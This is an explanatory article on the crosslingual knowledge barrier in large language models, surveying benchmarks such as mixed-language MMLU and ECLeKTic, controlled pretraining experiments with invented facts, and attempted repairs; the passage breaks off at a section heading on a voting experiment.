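# Crosslingual knowledge barriers in large language models

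## What the barrier is, and how tests on finished models reveal it

The crosslingual knowledge barrier is a large language model's failure to use in one language a fact that it learned in another. For example, German websites often name Tobias Meister as Brad Pitt's usual German dubbing voice, so a modern model should answer correctly when asked in German who dubs Pitt. Korean and Hebrew websites hardly mention Meister, so the same model may answer wrongly in Korean, even though it reads Korean well and its German answer suggests that it has the fact.

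*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test for such cases. Describing the test requires a few terms. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights (the numbers that training sets), without the answer being in the prompt. The source language is the language in which the model learned a fact, here German, and a target language is any other language in which someone asks for it. The crosslingual gap is the drop in accuracy from source-language to target-language questions. The term "crosslingual knowledge barrier" comes from *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024). The word "barrier" suggests that other languages can't reach the fact, but a drop in accuracy alone can't establish that. The model might store the fact in a form that only German prompts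 can reach, or it might store it in a form shared by all languages and recall it less reliably in Korean.

### Why translating a test is not enough

Chua and colleagues split a test item into three parts: the knowledge $K$ it requires, the context $C$ the model sees (usually the question), and the correct answer $O$. Multilingual performance is accuracy on items $(K_\ell, C_\ell, O_\ell)$, whose parts are all in one language $\ell$, averaged over several languages. Crosslingual performance is average accuracy on items $(K_\ell, C_{\ell'}, O_{\ell''})$, where the three languages can differ. For example, the crosslingual version of copying a sentence is translating it.

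These models translate well. On COMET, a score that predicts how people would rate a translation, GPT-4 got 88.71 from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, against 89.01 for Google Translate, and even the small open models came within 2.11 points of Google. Some of them do clearly worse when translating out of English (Llama3-8B got 79.32, against 88.80 for Google Translate). Clumsy writing might therefore spoil some free-form answers in a target language, but it can't explain failures on a multiple-choice test, where the model only has to read and pick a letter. Translation differs from the dubbing question mainly because the model has the source text in the prompt and doesn't need to recall anything about the world.

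Translating a whole test and comparing scores, the obvious way to look for a barrier, is close to useless as a measure of transfer. Chua and colleagues did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and all 15 of their models scored best in English. But textbook facts appear in every large language, so a model may have learned the same fact separately in English and French. It would then do well on the French test without any transfer. If it did badly, it might just have been trained on less French text.

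Translated tests also mix two opposing effects. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, separates proficiency in a language from access to knowledge through that language. Models are more proficient in English, but in nearly every case they have better access to local knowledge through the local language. Results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. MultiLoKo, a 2025 benchmark by Hupkes and Bogoychev, includes both locally written and translated questions for each of 31 languages. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) notes that accuracy on the two kinds differs by more than 20 points for some model-language pairs.

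### Mixing languages inside one question

Chua and colleagues got around this by mixing languages within a single question. If the question is in French and the options are in German or Italian, the model has to connect what it knows in those languages, so separate stores of knowledge aren't enough. Training data also contains few such mixed-language questions. In the "mixup" format, the question and its four options each appear in a language chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. In five milder formats, only part of the item is translated: the question, all the options, the question and the correct option, the correct option, or one wrong option.

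GPT-4 fell from 81.82 percent on English MMLU to 68.61 percent on the mixup version. Llama3-8B fell from 60.54 to 48.62, and the other small models for which the paper gives exact scores lost between 9 and 13 points. Guessing would score 25 percent. All 15 models scored lower on the mixup version, including some built specifically for multilingual use. Extending the test from five languages to 16 showed the largest gaps for languages with little training text, such as Bengali and Amharic.

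The knowledge barrier seems to be smaller than the headline numbers suggest. Models scored worst when only the correct option was in a foreign language, but when only a wrong option was, they scored higher than on the all-English test. Translating a wrong option doesn't give a model more knowledge, so the models must have been avoiding the option in a different language. Chua and colleagues also describe a bias against non-English options. The same bias must also affect the mixup format, where the correct option is usually not in English and a wrong option often is in English.

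Models also did better with only the question or only the options translated than with everything translated. If crossing from one language to another were the whole difficulty, a French question with English options should be harder than an item entirely in French. Chua and colleagues explain that the remaining English helps. This is plausible, but it means that the formats measure ability in English as well as transfer between languages.

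Newer models may also have less trouble with the mixed-language format. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 and other 2025 models on both mixed-language MMLU and ECLeKTic. They report a significant gap for every model on ECLeKTic but do not report the same for MMLU.

### ECLeKTic: facts with one home language

Goldman and colleagues test for the barrier through their choice of facts rather than the question format. They sampled 100 articles per language from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia in twelve languages, using only articles that had no counterpart in the other eleven and at least 100 views that year. Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators then removed questions that tested general knowledge or made no sense without the article, and added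 context that a foreign reader would need ("Survivor" became the Israeli adaptation of *Survivor*). The questions and answers were then translated into the other languages, and humans checked the translations. This left 384 questions, from 16 with German as the source language to 64 with Hindi, or 4,608 items across all twelve languages. Models answer without documents or web search, and another model grades the answers.

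The test's *overall* score is the share of items that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the target language. Its *transfer* score is the share of items answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the target language. The transfer score is included because many of these facts are obscure. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) points out that obscurity alone keeps accuracy on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo very low, even for strong models.

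Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model in the original paper, answered about 64 percent of questions correctly in the source language. It also answered 65.0 percent of those correctly in the target language (its transfer score), so its overall score, the percentage of questions correct in both languages, was 41.6. Of the 58 points it missed, 36 came from questions it got wrong in the source language and about 22 from questions it got right only in the source language. GPT-4o had a slightly higher transfer score (67.0) but a lower overall score (38.8). Olmo 2 7B, a small open model, had a transfer score of 17.2 and an overall score of 1.6.

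It's tempting to read a transfer score of 65 as "a third of the knowledge is stuck behind the barrier". That would be a mistake, and Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?*, show why. Models answer with some randomness, so put the same question to a model many times and let $s$ be the fraction of correct answers. Now suppose that there is no language gap whatsoever, so that $s$ is the same in the target language for every question. Given a correct answer in the source language, the chance of a correct one in the target language is

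$$\frac{\int s^2\,p(s)\,ds}{\int s\,p(s)\,ds},$$

where $p(s)$ describes how the questions spread between hopeless and certain. If they spread evenly from 0 to 1, this is $\frac{1/3}{1/2}$, or two thirds. A model with perfect transfer would score 67.

Real models do have a gap, but it looks much smaller in plain accuracy. Piratla and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 53.0 percent in source languages and 45.2 percent in target languages. Its overall score, which they call the transfer score and which counts only questions answered correctly in both, was 35.4. Theamount by which target accuracy exceeds this score, almost ten points, represents questions that GPT-5 got right in a target language but wrong in the source language, which a barrier between languages wouldn't cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the same pattern, with 58.7 percent in source languages, 46.5 percent in target languages and an overall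 score of 37.2. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Pro, has a higher overall score of 41.6 in another paper, which shows the risk of comparing figures across papers, since prompts and graders differ.

### Where newer models stand

In June 2026 Bajpai and colleagues published ECLeKTic results for twenty models and model settings, all measured in the same way. They asked each question ten times in each language, then fitted a straight line through zero relating the fraction of correct answers in the source language to the fraction in the target language. A slope of 100 percent means equal accuracy in both languages, and the slope doesn't rise just because a model knows more. The source accuracies below are the sum of the published target accuracy and gap.

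| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gap | Transfer score | Slope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 8.0 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 44.5 | 6.4 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 10.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 2.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 32.1 | 48.2 |

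The raw gap can be misleading. Gemma 3 1B, in the bottom row, has the smallest gap in the table because it recalls almost nothing in any language. At the top, Gemini 3 Flash has a transfer score 12 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their slopes are nearly equal, so most of the improvement comes from better recall in general.

Bajpai and colleagues conclude that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled, while transfer on two reasoning-heavy benchmarks in the same study is nearly solved. "Stalled" may be a bit strong, since the median slope rises from about 65 to 75 when the models are split by whether their training data ends before January 2025. This improvement is less certain than those on the reasoning benchmarks because, unlike them, it nearly disappears when the models are grouped another way. Every strong model in the study also still has some gap on ECLeKTic.

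### What makes the gap larger or smaller

The clearest pattern is by script, or writing system. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, Goldman and colleagues found transfer scores between pairs of languages ranging from 23.5 (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100.0 (German to Indonesian). Each pair's score rests on very few questions, at most 16 for German to Indonesian, so the extremes are not very reliable, but the grouping by script is clear. Languages in Latin script transfer well to each other, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European ones. Japanese does better with Chinese, with which it shares characters, than with other languages. Scores also differ by direction, with Hindi averaging 78.6 as a source and 59.6 as a target.

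Bajpai and colleagues found the same thing across all their models, with an average slope of 79.1 when source and target share a script and 61.7 when they don't. Changing the script made almost no difference on grade-school mathematics or on a multiple-choice test of conceptual knowledge. They suggest that it hurts factual recall because the model has to match a name in one script with the same name in another, while the names in a math problem don't affect the answer.

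Larger models transfer knowledge between languages better, but the gains shrink as size increases. Goldman and colleagues tested seven versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, from half a billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to more than 70 billion. The overall score kept rising, mostly because larger models could recall more facts in the source language. The transfer score climbed steeply up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. Gemma 3's transfer score also levelled off, rising from 48 at 1 billion parameters to 64 at 12 billion and staying there at 27 billion.

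Then there is the experiment with hints. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash progressively more help:

| Help in the prompt | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4 |
| Name of the source language | 70.0 |
| Source language and title of the Wikipedia article | 75.8 |
| The relevant text, in the source language | 96.0 |

In the last row, the text contains the answer, so the model doesn't need to recall it. This row shows that the model can connect a Korean question with a German passage. The middle rows use hints, such as telling the model that the fact is a German one. These hints don't reveal who dubs Brad Pitt, yet they raise the score by almost 8 points. At least some of the missing facts were therefore already in the weights, and the model could retrieve them in the target language with a hint.

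Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for supplied documents with newer models in *Where's Waldo?*. They put two documents in the prompt, only one of which contained the relevant fact, and used facts too recent for the models to have learned. The language of the question made little or no significant difference for GPT-5.5 and other closed models. Three open models with 8 billion parameters still lost 12 to 18 points when the question was in English and the fact was in another language, so reading across languages isn't entirely solved for small models either.

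### Nobody knows what the models read

These tests rely on assumptions about training data. Chua and colleagues assume that a model has rarely seen questions in mixed languages. Goldman and colleagues assume that a fact with a Wikipedia article in only one language is common in that language and scarce in others. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check either assumption directly. For example, if a model learned about German dubbing actors from a Korean fan site, the test would wrongly count its correct answers in Korean as crosslingual transfer.

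Goldman and colleagues tested how much their choice of articles mattered. They built a second set of 964 questions from heavily viewed articles, each asked only in languages without an article on the subject, and the results hardly changed (Gemini 2.0 Pro had a transfer score of 67.8). This suggests that the obscurity of the original articles had little effect on the results, but the second set still uses Wikipedia as a proxy for all of a model's training data.

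A check by Piratla and colleagues raises doubts about the method. They counted how many languages the person or place in each ECLeKTic question is mentioned in on the web, and found that this count poorly predicts how many languages a model answers correctly in. For example, one question asks which body part of the goddess fell at Pavagadh, a hill in India. Web pages mention Pavagadh only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet the model answers correctly in almost every language. The model may have transferred the fact between languages, or the count may have missed some mentions. Tests on a finished model can't distinguish these explanations, which is why Chua and colleagues also taught models new material in English only, about Harry Potter and invented authors, and then tested them on it in other languages.

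## Teaching a fact in one language and asking for it in another

Experimenters can know which language a model learned a fact in if they teach it the fact themselves. Chua and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. For one experiment, they picked 4,348 English documents from a large collection of Wikipedia text, choosing those that resembled a Harry Potter fan wiki or contained the name of a character or spell. They then asked the models 300 multiple-choice questions about the books, in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Fine-tuning raised the English scores, but the models still did worse in the other four languages.

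This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models already knew a fair amount about Harry Potter and did best in English before the fine-tuning. Most of the gap measured afterwards may have existed before, so it doesn't show how much of the new material transferred across languages.

The second experiment avoids this problem by using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 authors whom GPT-4 invented, so no model could have read about them before. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on the English version, then asked rephrased questions in the same five languages, and the models again did best in English. After English fine-tuning, the models tended to answer in English whatever the language of the question, so the researchers scored every answer by its word overlap with the correct English text. A correct answer in French would therefore lose points, which means the measured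 gap reflects both missing knowledge and the language of the answers.

### Taking facts out of the Persian text

Researchers can also start with ordinary facts and remove them from the training text in one language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Persian web text. They chose 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, and deleted every Persian sentence that named the subject of any of them, which removed 8.5 percent of the Persian text.

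For each fact, the test compares five versions of a Persian sentence, one with the right answer and four with plausible wrong ones. The version the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer, so guessing would score 20 percent. Of the facts the model got right in English, it got 39.9 percent right in Persian.

The comparison figures suggest less transfer than the 39.9 percent score does. Among facts that the model got wrong in English, it got 24.4 percent right in Persian. The original English model, with no Persian training, scored 27.5 percent on the facts it had right in English. If 24.4 percent is the success rate without transfer, then only about a fifth of the facts transferred, since $(39.9-24.4)/(100-24.4)\approx 0.21$. With nothing deleted, the score was 59.7. Oji and colleagues therefore conclude that transfer is limited at most.

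The controls make this more convincing. Deleting a similar amount of text but keeping every sentence about the chosen subjects left the score at 61.6, so the drop came from losing the facts rather than from having less text. Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer left the score at 48.9. The model could apparently still learn the fact from neighbouring sentences, so searching for single sentences may not establish what a model has read.

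Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in English. It was near the guessing level for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46 to 51 percent for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. To test whether the model failed simply because it had never seen the names in Persian script, Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the name but no relevant fact. Familiarity with the spelling didn't seem to be enough, since the transfer score fell further, to 35.6, although Persian accuracy rose slightly when they phrased the test as questions.

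### What one exposure in another language is worth

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) controlled the whole of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on text that was half English and half a second language, and added 2,048 invented facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact and language, another model wrote 200 to 300 short texts in varied styles, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. The researchers respelled the invented names in each script, so English and Arabic had no tokens in common, even in the names.

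The facts came in 16 groups of 128. Each group had a different combination of exposures in the two languages, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in each. After training, the model answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language, with four options per question.

Suppose that a model met a fact $n_A$ times in language $A$ and $n_B$ times in language $B$, and let $y$ be its accuracy on questions about that fact in language $A$. Gaber and colleagues fit a straight-line relation to all the facts:

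$$y = c+\beta_A n_A+\beta_B n_B+\text{error}.$$

The slope $\beta_A$ is the accuracy gained per exposure in the language of the question, $\beta_B$ is the same for the other language, and $c$ is the fitted accuracy with no exposures. The equivalence score from $B$ to $A$ is $100\times\beta_B/\beta_A$. A score of 100 means that an exposure in either language raises accuracy equally, and a score of 0 means that exposures in the other language don't help. Dividing by $\beta_A$ removes differences in how well a model learns facts in general. Those differences made some of the raw gaps on ECLeKTic hard to interpret.

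For example, when the smaller English–Arabic model was asked questions in English, the fitted slopes were $4.90\times10^{-4}$ per English exposure and $3.12\times10^{-6}$ per Arabic exposure. At these slopes, 1,000 English texts about Arqous raise accuracy by 49 percentage points, while 1,000 Arabic texts raise it by 0.3 points. The score is $100\times(3.12\times10^{-6})/(4.90\times10^{-4})$, or 0.64 percent. Averaging this with the score for Arabic questions gives 0.9 percent.

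The estimate was 1.9 percent for English–Russian and 5.9 percent for English–Arabic at 7 billion parameters. These estimates are noisy. The 95 percent interval for the 0.9 estimate runs from −5.5 to 7.4, so it is compatible with no transfer.

### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and much else, so it is unclear from these results what blocks the transfer. Gaber and colleagues therefore trained a model on two copies of English that differ only in their token numbers. The second copy adds 65,536 to every number, so if "celery" were token 500 in the first copy, it would be token 66,036 in the second. Nothing in the numbers indicates that the two tokens mean the same thing.

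The score was −2.6 percent, which is within noise of zero. It was −1.5 percent at 7 billion parameters, and −0.1 percent when the model read the same documents in both copies of the language. So separate tokens are enough to produce a barrier between otherwise identical languages.

The model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, help to explain this. The model had learned a similar overall arrangement of words for each copy of English, and a single linear map could line the two up fairly well. But without that map, the embeddings of matching tokens were hardly more alike than those of random pairs, because the model had learned the two copies separately.

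The researchers then forced each pair of matching tokens to share part of their embeddings. Sharing 20 percent of the numbers in each embedding gave a score of 8.6, and sharing 50 percent gave 82.7. Sharing a few tokens completely also worked. When the copies shared only the most frequent 2 percent of tokens, which make up about half of running text, the score was 59.9. This may partly explain why languages in the same script do better on ECLeKTic, since they share many names and word pieces.

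When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that could change during pretraining, the score was 78.6. Gaber and colleagues take this shortfall as a sign that pretraining drives aligned tokens apart. The drift was modest, though, and matching embeddings still had a similarity of 0.94 at the end, where 1 means identical.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, ran a similar test on two to eight copies of English and got a more favourable result. With an identical start, their model predicted text as efficiently as one trained on a single copy. They measured prediction rather than recall of particular facts, so both results can be right.

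Howe and Wingate's translation experiment bears more directly on why models that translate well still fail to share facts. They added training examples in which the same text appears in two copies, and the models soon learned to translate between the copies almost perfectly. With two copies, this did not reduce the inefficiency of learning English twice, even in a model with about a billion parameters. With eight copies at that size, it did help, but only once translations made up half of the training data. They cannot fully explain why more copies make sharing easier, but a model can evidently learn to translate without merging what it has learned in the two languages.

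### Trying to join the languages during pretraining

Gaber and colleagues tried two existing remedies on English and Arabic. Language mixing replaces random words in some of the training documents with their dictionary translations. The best of nine settings scored 2.2 percent. Activation alignment adds a training objective to make the model's internal activations for matching passages more similar, and its best setting scored 2.5 percent. Given the noise, neither score is a clear improvement on 0.9 percent.

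Still, language mixing reached 71.8 percent between the two copies of English, so it can link separate tokens when every word has an exact counterpart. Arabic and English words rarely match that closely. The alignment test also relied on rough matches, because the researchers cut each document and its translation into the same number of chunks and paired the chunks by position. Neither result is direct evidence about mixed-language fine-tuning, which starts from an already trained model.

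Rewriting Arabic in English words did help. A dictionary replaces each Arabic word with an English one but keeps the Arabic word order and grammar, which produces text like "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". A number distinguishes Arabic words that have the same English translation, so a program can reverse the process and users can still read and write Arabic. This raised the English–Arabic score to 12.6 percent, and doing the same with Russian raised the English–Russian score to 23.3 percent. However, the method makes Arabic texts about 30 percent longer in tokens.

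The gain depends on shared meanings. With a shuffled dictionary, which gives each Arabic word an unrelated English one, the score was 3.0. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave a score of −0.3. Even the proper dictionary leaves most of the barrier in place, so separate tokens can't fully explain the barrier between real languages. Dictionary errors and differences in grammar may account for some of the rest.

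The size of the gain also depends on how one measures it. Accuracy climbs steeply over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off, so a straight line fits it poorly. Gaber and colleagues also fitted a curve,

$$y=a\log(n_A+w\,n_B+1)+b,$$

in which $w$ is the number of exposures in language $A$ that one exposure in language $B$ is worth. Multiplying it by 100 gives a second equivalence score:

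| Setting | Score from the line (%) | Score from the curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, 360M | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| With word-by-word translation | 12.6 | 0.49 |
| English–Arabic, 7B | 5.9 | 0.09 |
| With word-by-word translation | 12.5 | 0.28 |
| Two copies of English, 360M | −2.6 | 0.09 |
| With an identical start | 78.6 | 45.1 |
| With 99.9% of each embedding shared | 99.0 | 87.7 |

According to the curve, 1,000 exposures in translated Arabic are worth only about five in English, though they can still raise accuracy noticeably because the first few exposures matter most. The apparent benefit of a larger model also disappears. Gaber and colleagues prefer the line because the curve's three parameters can compensate for one another, which makes $w$ hard to estimate precisely. Under both methods, ordinary pretraining transfers almost nothing here and shared embeddings transfer nearly everything,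 but the value of word-by-word translation is much less certain.

### When small models merge two languages

Models can sometimes transfer facts between languages that use separate tokens. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 2 million parameters on artificial languages, each a set of sentence patterns for stating where and when people were born and died. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

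The difference appeared early in training. Models that transferred poorly came to have similar internal representations for sentences in the same language, even when the sentences stated different facts, while models that transferred well had similar representations for the same fact in both languages. A score based on this similarity had a 0.97 correlation with accuracy in the other language. The correlation alone doesn't prove that sharing representations across languages causes transfer, since models that saw more facts in both languages did better on both measures.

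Blum and colleagues therefore changed the training data to test two possible causes. The first is how well the language predicts the answer. If Spanish texts mention Madrid more often than German texts do, then even before a model has learned any individual facts, it can improve its guesses by keeping track of the language. Transfer improved when the researchers added new facts that made each city and year equally common in both languages, even when no fact appeared in both. Adding the same number of facts but increasing the imbalance made transfer worse.

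The second cause is how easily the model can tell the languages apart. When the models read single characters instead of whole words, transfer was better if both languages used lowercase letters than if one used capitals. This fits the pattern by script in finished models, because Greek letters identify the language, while Spanish and Italian share most of their letters.

These models reached 100 percent while the two copies of English stayed near zero, probably because names, cities and years had the same tokens in both artificial languages. The models only had to connect the sentence patterns around them. *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) had already found, in a synthetic task based on the board game Othello, that tokens shared between languages help a model align them. But it also found that a language-neutral representation isn't enough for transfer, which is hard to reconcile with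 the close link that Blum and colleagues report.

Findings also differ on the effect of longer training. Training ten times as long didn't improve transfer between the artificial languages. But Riemenschneider and Frank studied three multilingual models in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* and found that language-specific representations gradually converged during pretraining. Larger and more varied training data might allow representations to merge later in training, though convergence doesn't guarantee that facts will transfer.

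### How far this carries over to large models

The experiments that control pretraining from the start use models with at most 7 billion parameters, and most are far smaller. They train each model on two languages, or on copies of one, whereas a commercial model learns dozens, and a third language might connect two others. Gaber and colleagues ran each setting only once, so their intervals don't include the variation between training runs. They also didn't train their models further to follow instructions or reason through a question. Such training might help a model use facts it already holds.

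Parallel text may matter most. The English and Arabic collections were translations of each other, and Gaber and colleagues split them so that no model saw the same document in both languages. The web contains many translated pages, bilingual dictionaries and posts that switch language halfway, so a score near zero without such material doesn't imply a score near zero for GPT-5 or Gemini. How much parallel text would help is also unclear. Facts stated in both languages improved transfer in the artificial languages, but translation pairs didn't improve it between two copies of English.

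## Attempts at repair, and what they reveal about the cause

A repair that works can help explain the barrier. If a model starts answering correctly in Korean after a change that taught it no new facts, it must already have stored those facts in a form it could use to answer Korean questions. If the model improves only when it is taught the facts again in Korean, it probably could not use what it had stored to answer those questions. However, a repair can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to facts, such as by making the model better at the test's format.

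### Changing the prompt

Chua and colleagues started with the simplest repairs, which change only the prompt. They tested them on the mixup version of MMLU, in which the question and options appear in randomly chosen languages. One repair relabelled the options with lowercase letters or numbers instead of A to D, and another added a warning that the question and options could be in different languages. Neither helped, as Llama3-8B scored 48.62 percent with the ordinary prompt, about 44 percent with either set of new labels and about 48 percent with the warning.

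Asking models to translate everything into English before answering lowered some models' scores, with Mistral-7B falling from 47.86 to 42.27. The drop is weak evidence about what the models know, because they sometimes kept writing after the translation and never picked an option.

Worked examples did raise GPT-4's score, from 68.61 to 73.58 with five English examples from the same subject in the prompt, and to 77.71 with five mixed-language examples. It scored 81.82 on the English test. Five examples can't teach a model law or chemistry, so GPT-4 had probably lost many of its points for some reason other than missing knowledge. The mixed-language examples may have reduced its bias towards English options by showing that the right answer is often in another language.

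The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, though, because its English score comes from a test without examples. Llama3-8B was tested with and without examples on both the English and mixup versions. Examples raised its English score from 60.54 to 65.00 and its mixup score from 48.62 to 51.65, so the gap grew from 11.9 to 13.4 points. GPT-4's remaining gap may likewise be more than four points.

### Mixed-language fine-tuning

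Chua and colleagues then tried changing the model itself, with a method they call mixed-language fine-tuning. They take ordinary English documents and randomly assign each unit of text, which can be a whole document, a sentence or a group of a few words, to English, French, German, Spanish or Italian. They translate the units not assigned to English and train the model on the result. With sentences as the unit, an article about a battle might open in German, continue in Italian and end in English.

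With this method, each unit appears in only one language, so the training set stays about as large as the English original. The model has to use a German sentence to predict an Italian one that follows it. In training on parallel texts, by contrast, the model sees the same passage in two languages and can learn which words correspond.

Fine-tuning Llama3-8B took only 200 steps on batches of 32 examples from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or about 20 minutes on two graphics processors at the reported speed. With word-level mixing, its mixup score rose from 48.62 to 50.88 while its English score slipped from 60.54 to 60.28. This narrowed the gap by about a fifth, from 11.9 points to 9.4. Adding five mixed-language examples to the prompt raised the fine-tuned model's mixup score to 54.64, three points higher than the same examples achieved without fine-tuning.

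It's hard to say how much of this improvement comes from better use of knowledge. The gains were most apparent on the mixup test and on the version where only the correct option is in a foreign language. A bias against foreign options lowers accuracy most in these two formats, so a model that had only adapted to switching languages would improve in the same places.

The Harry Potter quiz avoids part of this problem, because each question and its options are all in one language. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixed-language version of WikiText-2, a smaller Wikipedia collection in which a keyword search found no Harry Potter characters or spells. These models did better on the quiz than models fine-tuned on the same text in English. They also improved in 11 languages that the fine-tuning text didn't include, such as Russian, Hindi and Amharic. They can't have learned the answers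 from that text, so they must have become better at using knowledge they already had or better at taking the quiz.

Scores on the English quiz rose too. A model that learned about Harry Potter mostly from English text doesn't need to carry those facts across languages to answer an English question, so some of the improvement must come from something more general, which could also explain much of the improvement in Russian or Hindi. Chua and colleagues note the English gains but don't explain them. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a model in the same way after it had learned invented facts in only one language, then check whether scores rose more in the other languages than in the source language.

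Later work on similar methods has mostly measured general ability. In *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026) mixed sentences in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese while training Gemma-2-2B to follow instructions. This raised the model's average score across the four languages on MMLU and a reading test, but neither test records which language a fact came from.

In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on answers sampled in several languages, hoping to draw on knowledge that is stronger in some languages than others. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score over five benchmarks rose from 28.64 to 32.15. Most of the gain came from grade-school mathematics, where the score rose from 24.87 to 38.25, while the score on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 49.07 to 47.65.

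### Swapping words during pretraining

Mixing languages earlier, during pretraining, might do more. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) test a method called LINK, which replaces random English words in the training text with translations from Wiktionary, without trying to keep the grammar correct. They trained their models on about 40 times as much English as German, French, Chinese or Hindi, to imitate a language with little text online. In the main setting, LINK altered 90 percent of the English data and replaced up to 70 percent of the words.

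At 1.3 billion parameters, average scores rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points in the four target languages and fell by 1.3 to 3.5 points in English. The tests cover school science, common sense and the prediction of missing words. None tests whether the model can use a fact in another language when that fact appeared only in its English training data. LINK's results therefore measure general task performance, which would also improve if the model had simply learned more German words.

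In one control, Sedova and colleagues altered only the scientific documents, about 4.5 percent of the English data, and accuracy on German science questions rose from 38.1 to 39.3 percent. When they altered everything except those documents, it rose to 40.5 percent. They interpret this larger gain as indirect transfer of scientific knowledge, but broad exposure to German vocabulary would explain it just as well. Gaber and colleagues did track individual facts when they swapped words during pretraining, and almost none transferred between English and Arabic.

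Word swapping may still make a model's representations of different languages more similar. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese text that switched languages between words or sentences. The models' representations of matching passages in different languages became more alike, especially when the scripts differed, and stayed that way through later training on single-language documents. The Othello experiments showed, however, that similar representations don't guarantee that facts transfer.

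### Wrong answers or scattered answers

All of these repairs assume that knowledge transfers poorly between languages. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, a retitled version of the paper cited earlier. They argue that models can usually reach the fact from the target language but recall it with less certainty.

One example is the question of when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was established. The answer, 1992, comes from a Hindi Wikipedia article. If a model could retrieve the fact only in Hindi, it would have to guess in Hebrew, and its guesses could centre on any year. If its Hebrew answers were merely less certain, they would scatter around 1992.

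The formal version gives every possible answer a score. Let $z_s$ be the list of scores in the source language. The model answers at random with probabilities

$$p_{\text{source}}=\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_s z_s),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and a larger $\alpha$ makes the top answer more dominant. In the scatter case, the target language has the same scores but a smaller multiplier, so $p_{\text{target}}=\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_t z_s)$. The favourite answer stays the same and the model just gives it less often. In the locked case, the target language has a different list $z_b$ with a different favourite.

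Asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer can distinguish scattered errors from a locked-in wrong answer. Suppose the correct year is 1992, and it appears in 80 percent of a model's Hindi answers and 40 percent of its Hebrew ones, with the other Hebrew answers spread thinly over many years. A single Hebrew answer is usually wrong, but the most common of many will be 1992. Now suppose instead that 40 percent of the Hebrew answers are 1975 and only 10 percent are 1992. The more answers are counted, the more certain 1975 is to win. Voting therefore makes the two languages agree more often in the scattered case and less often in the locked one.

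Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, didn't have the same effect as voting, though in theory it should. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature, but at zero it answered 1986 every time. Piratla and colleagues suspect that a low temperature also changes the text the model writes before its answer. They used repeated sampling instead. The Gemini example doesn't fit their simple model very neatly.

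### What the voting experiment found

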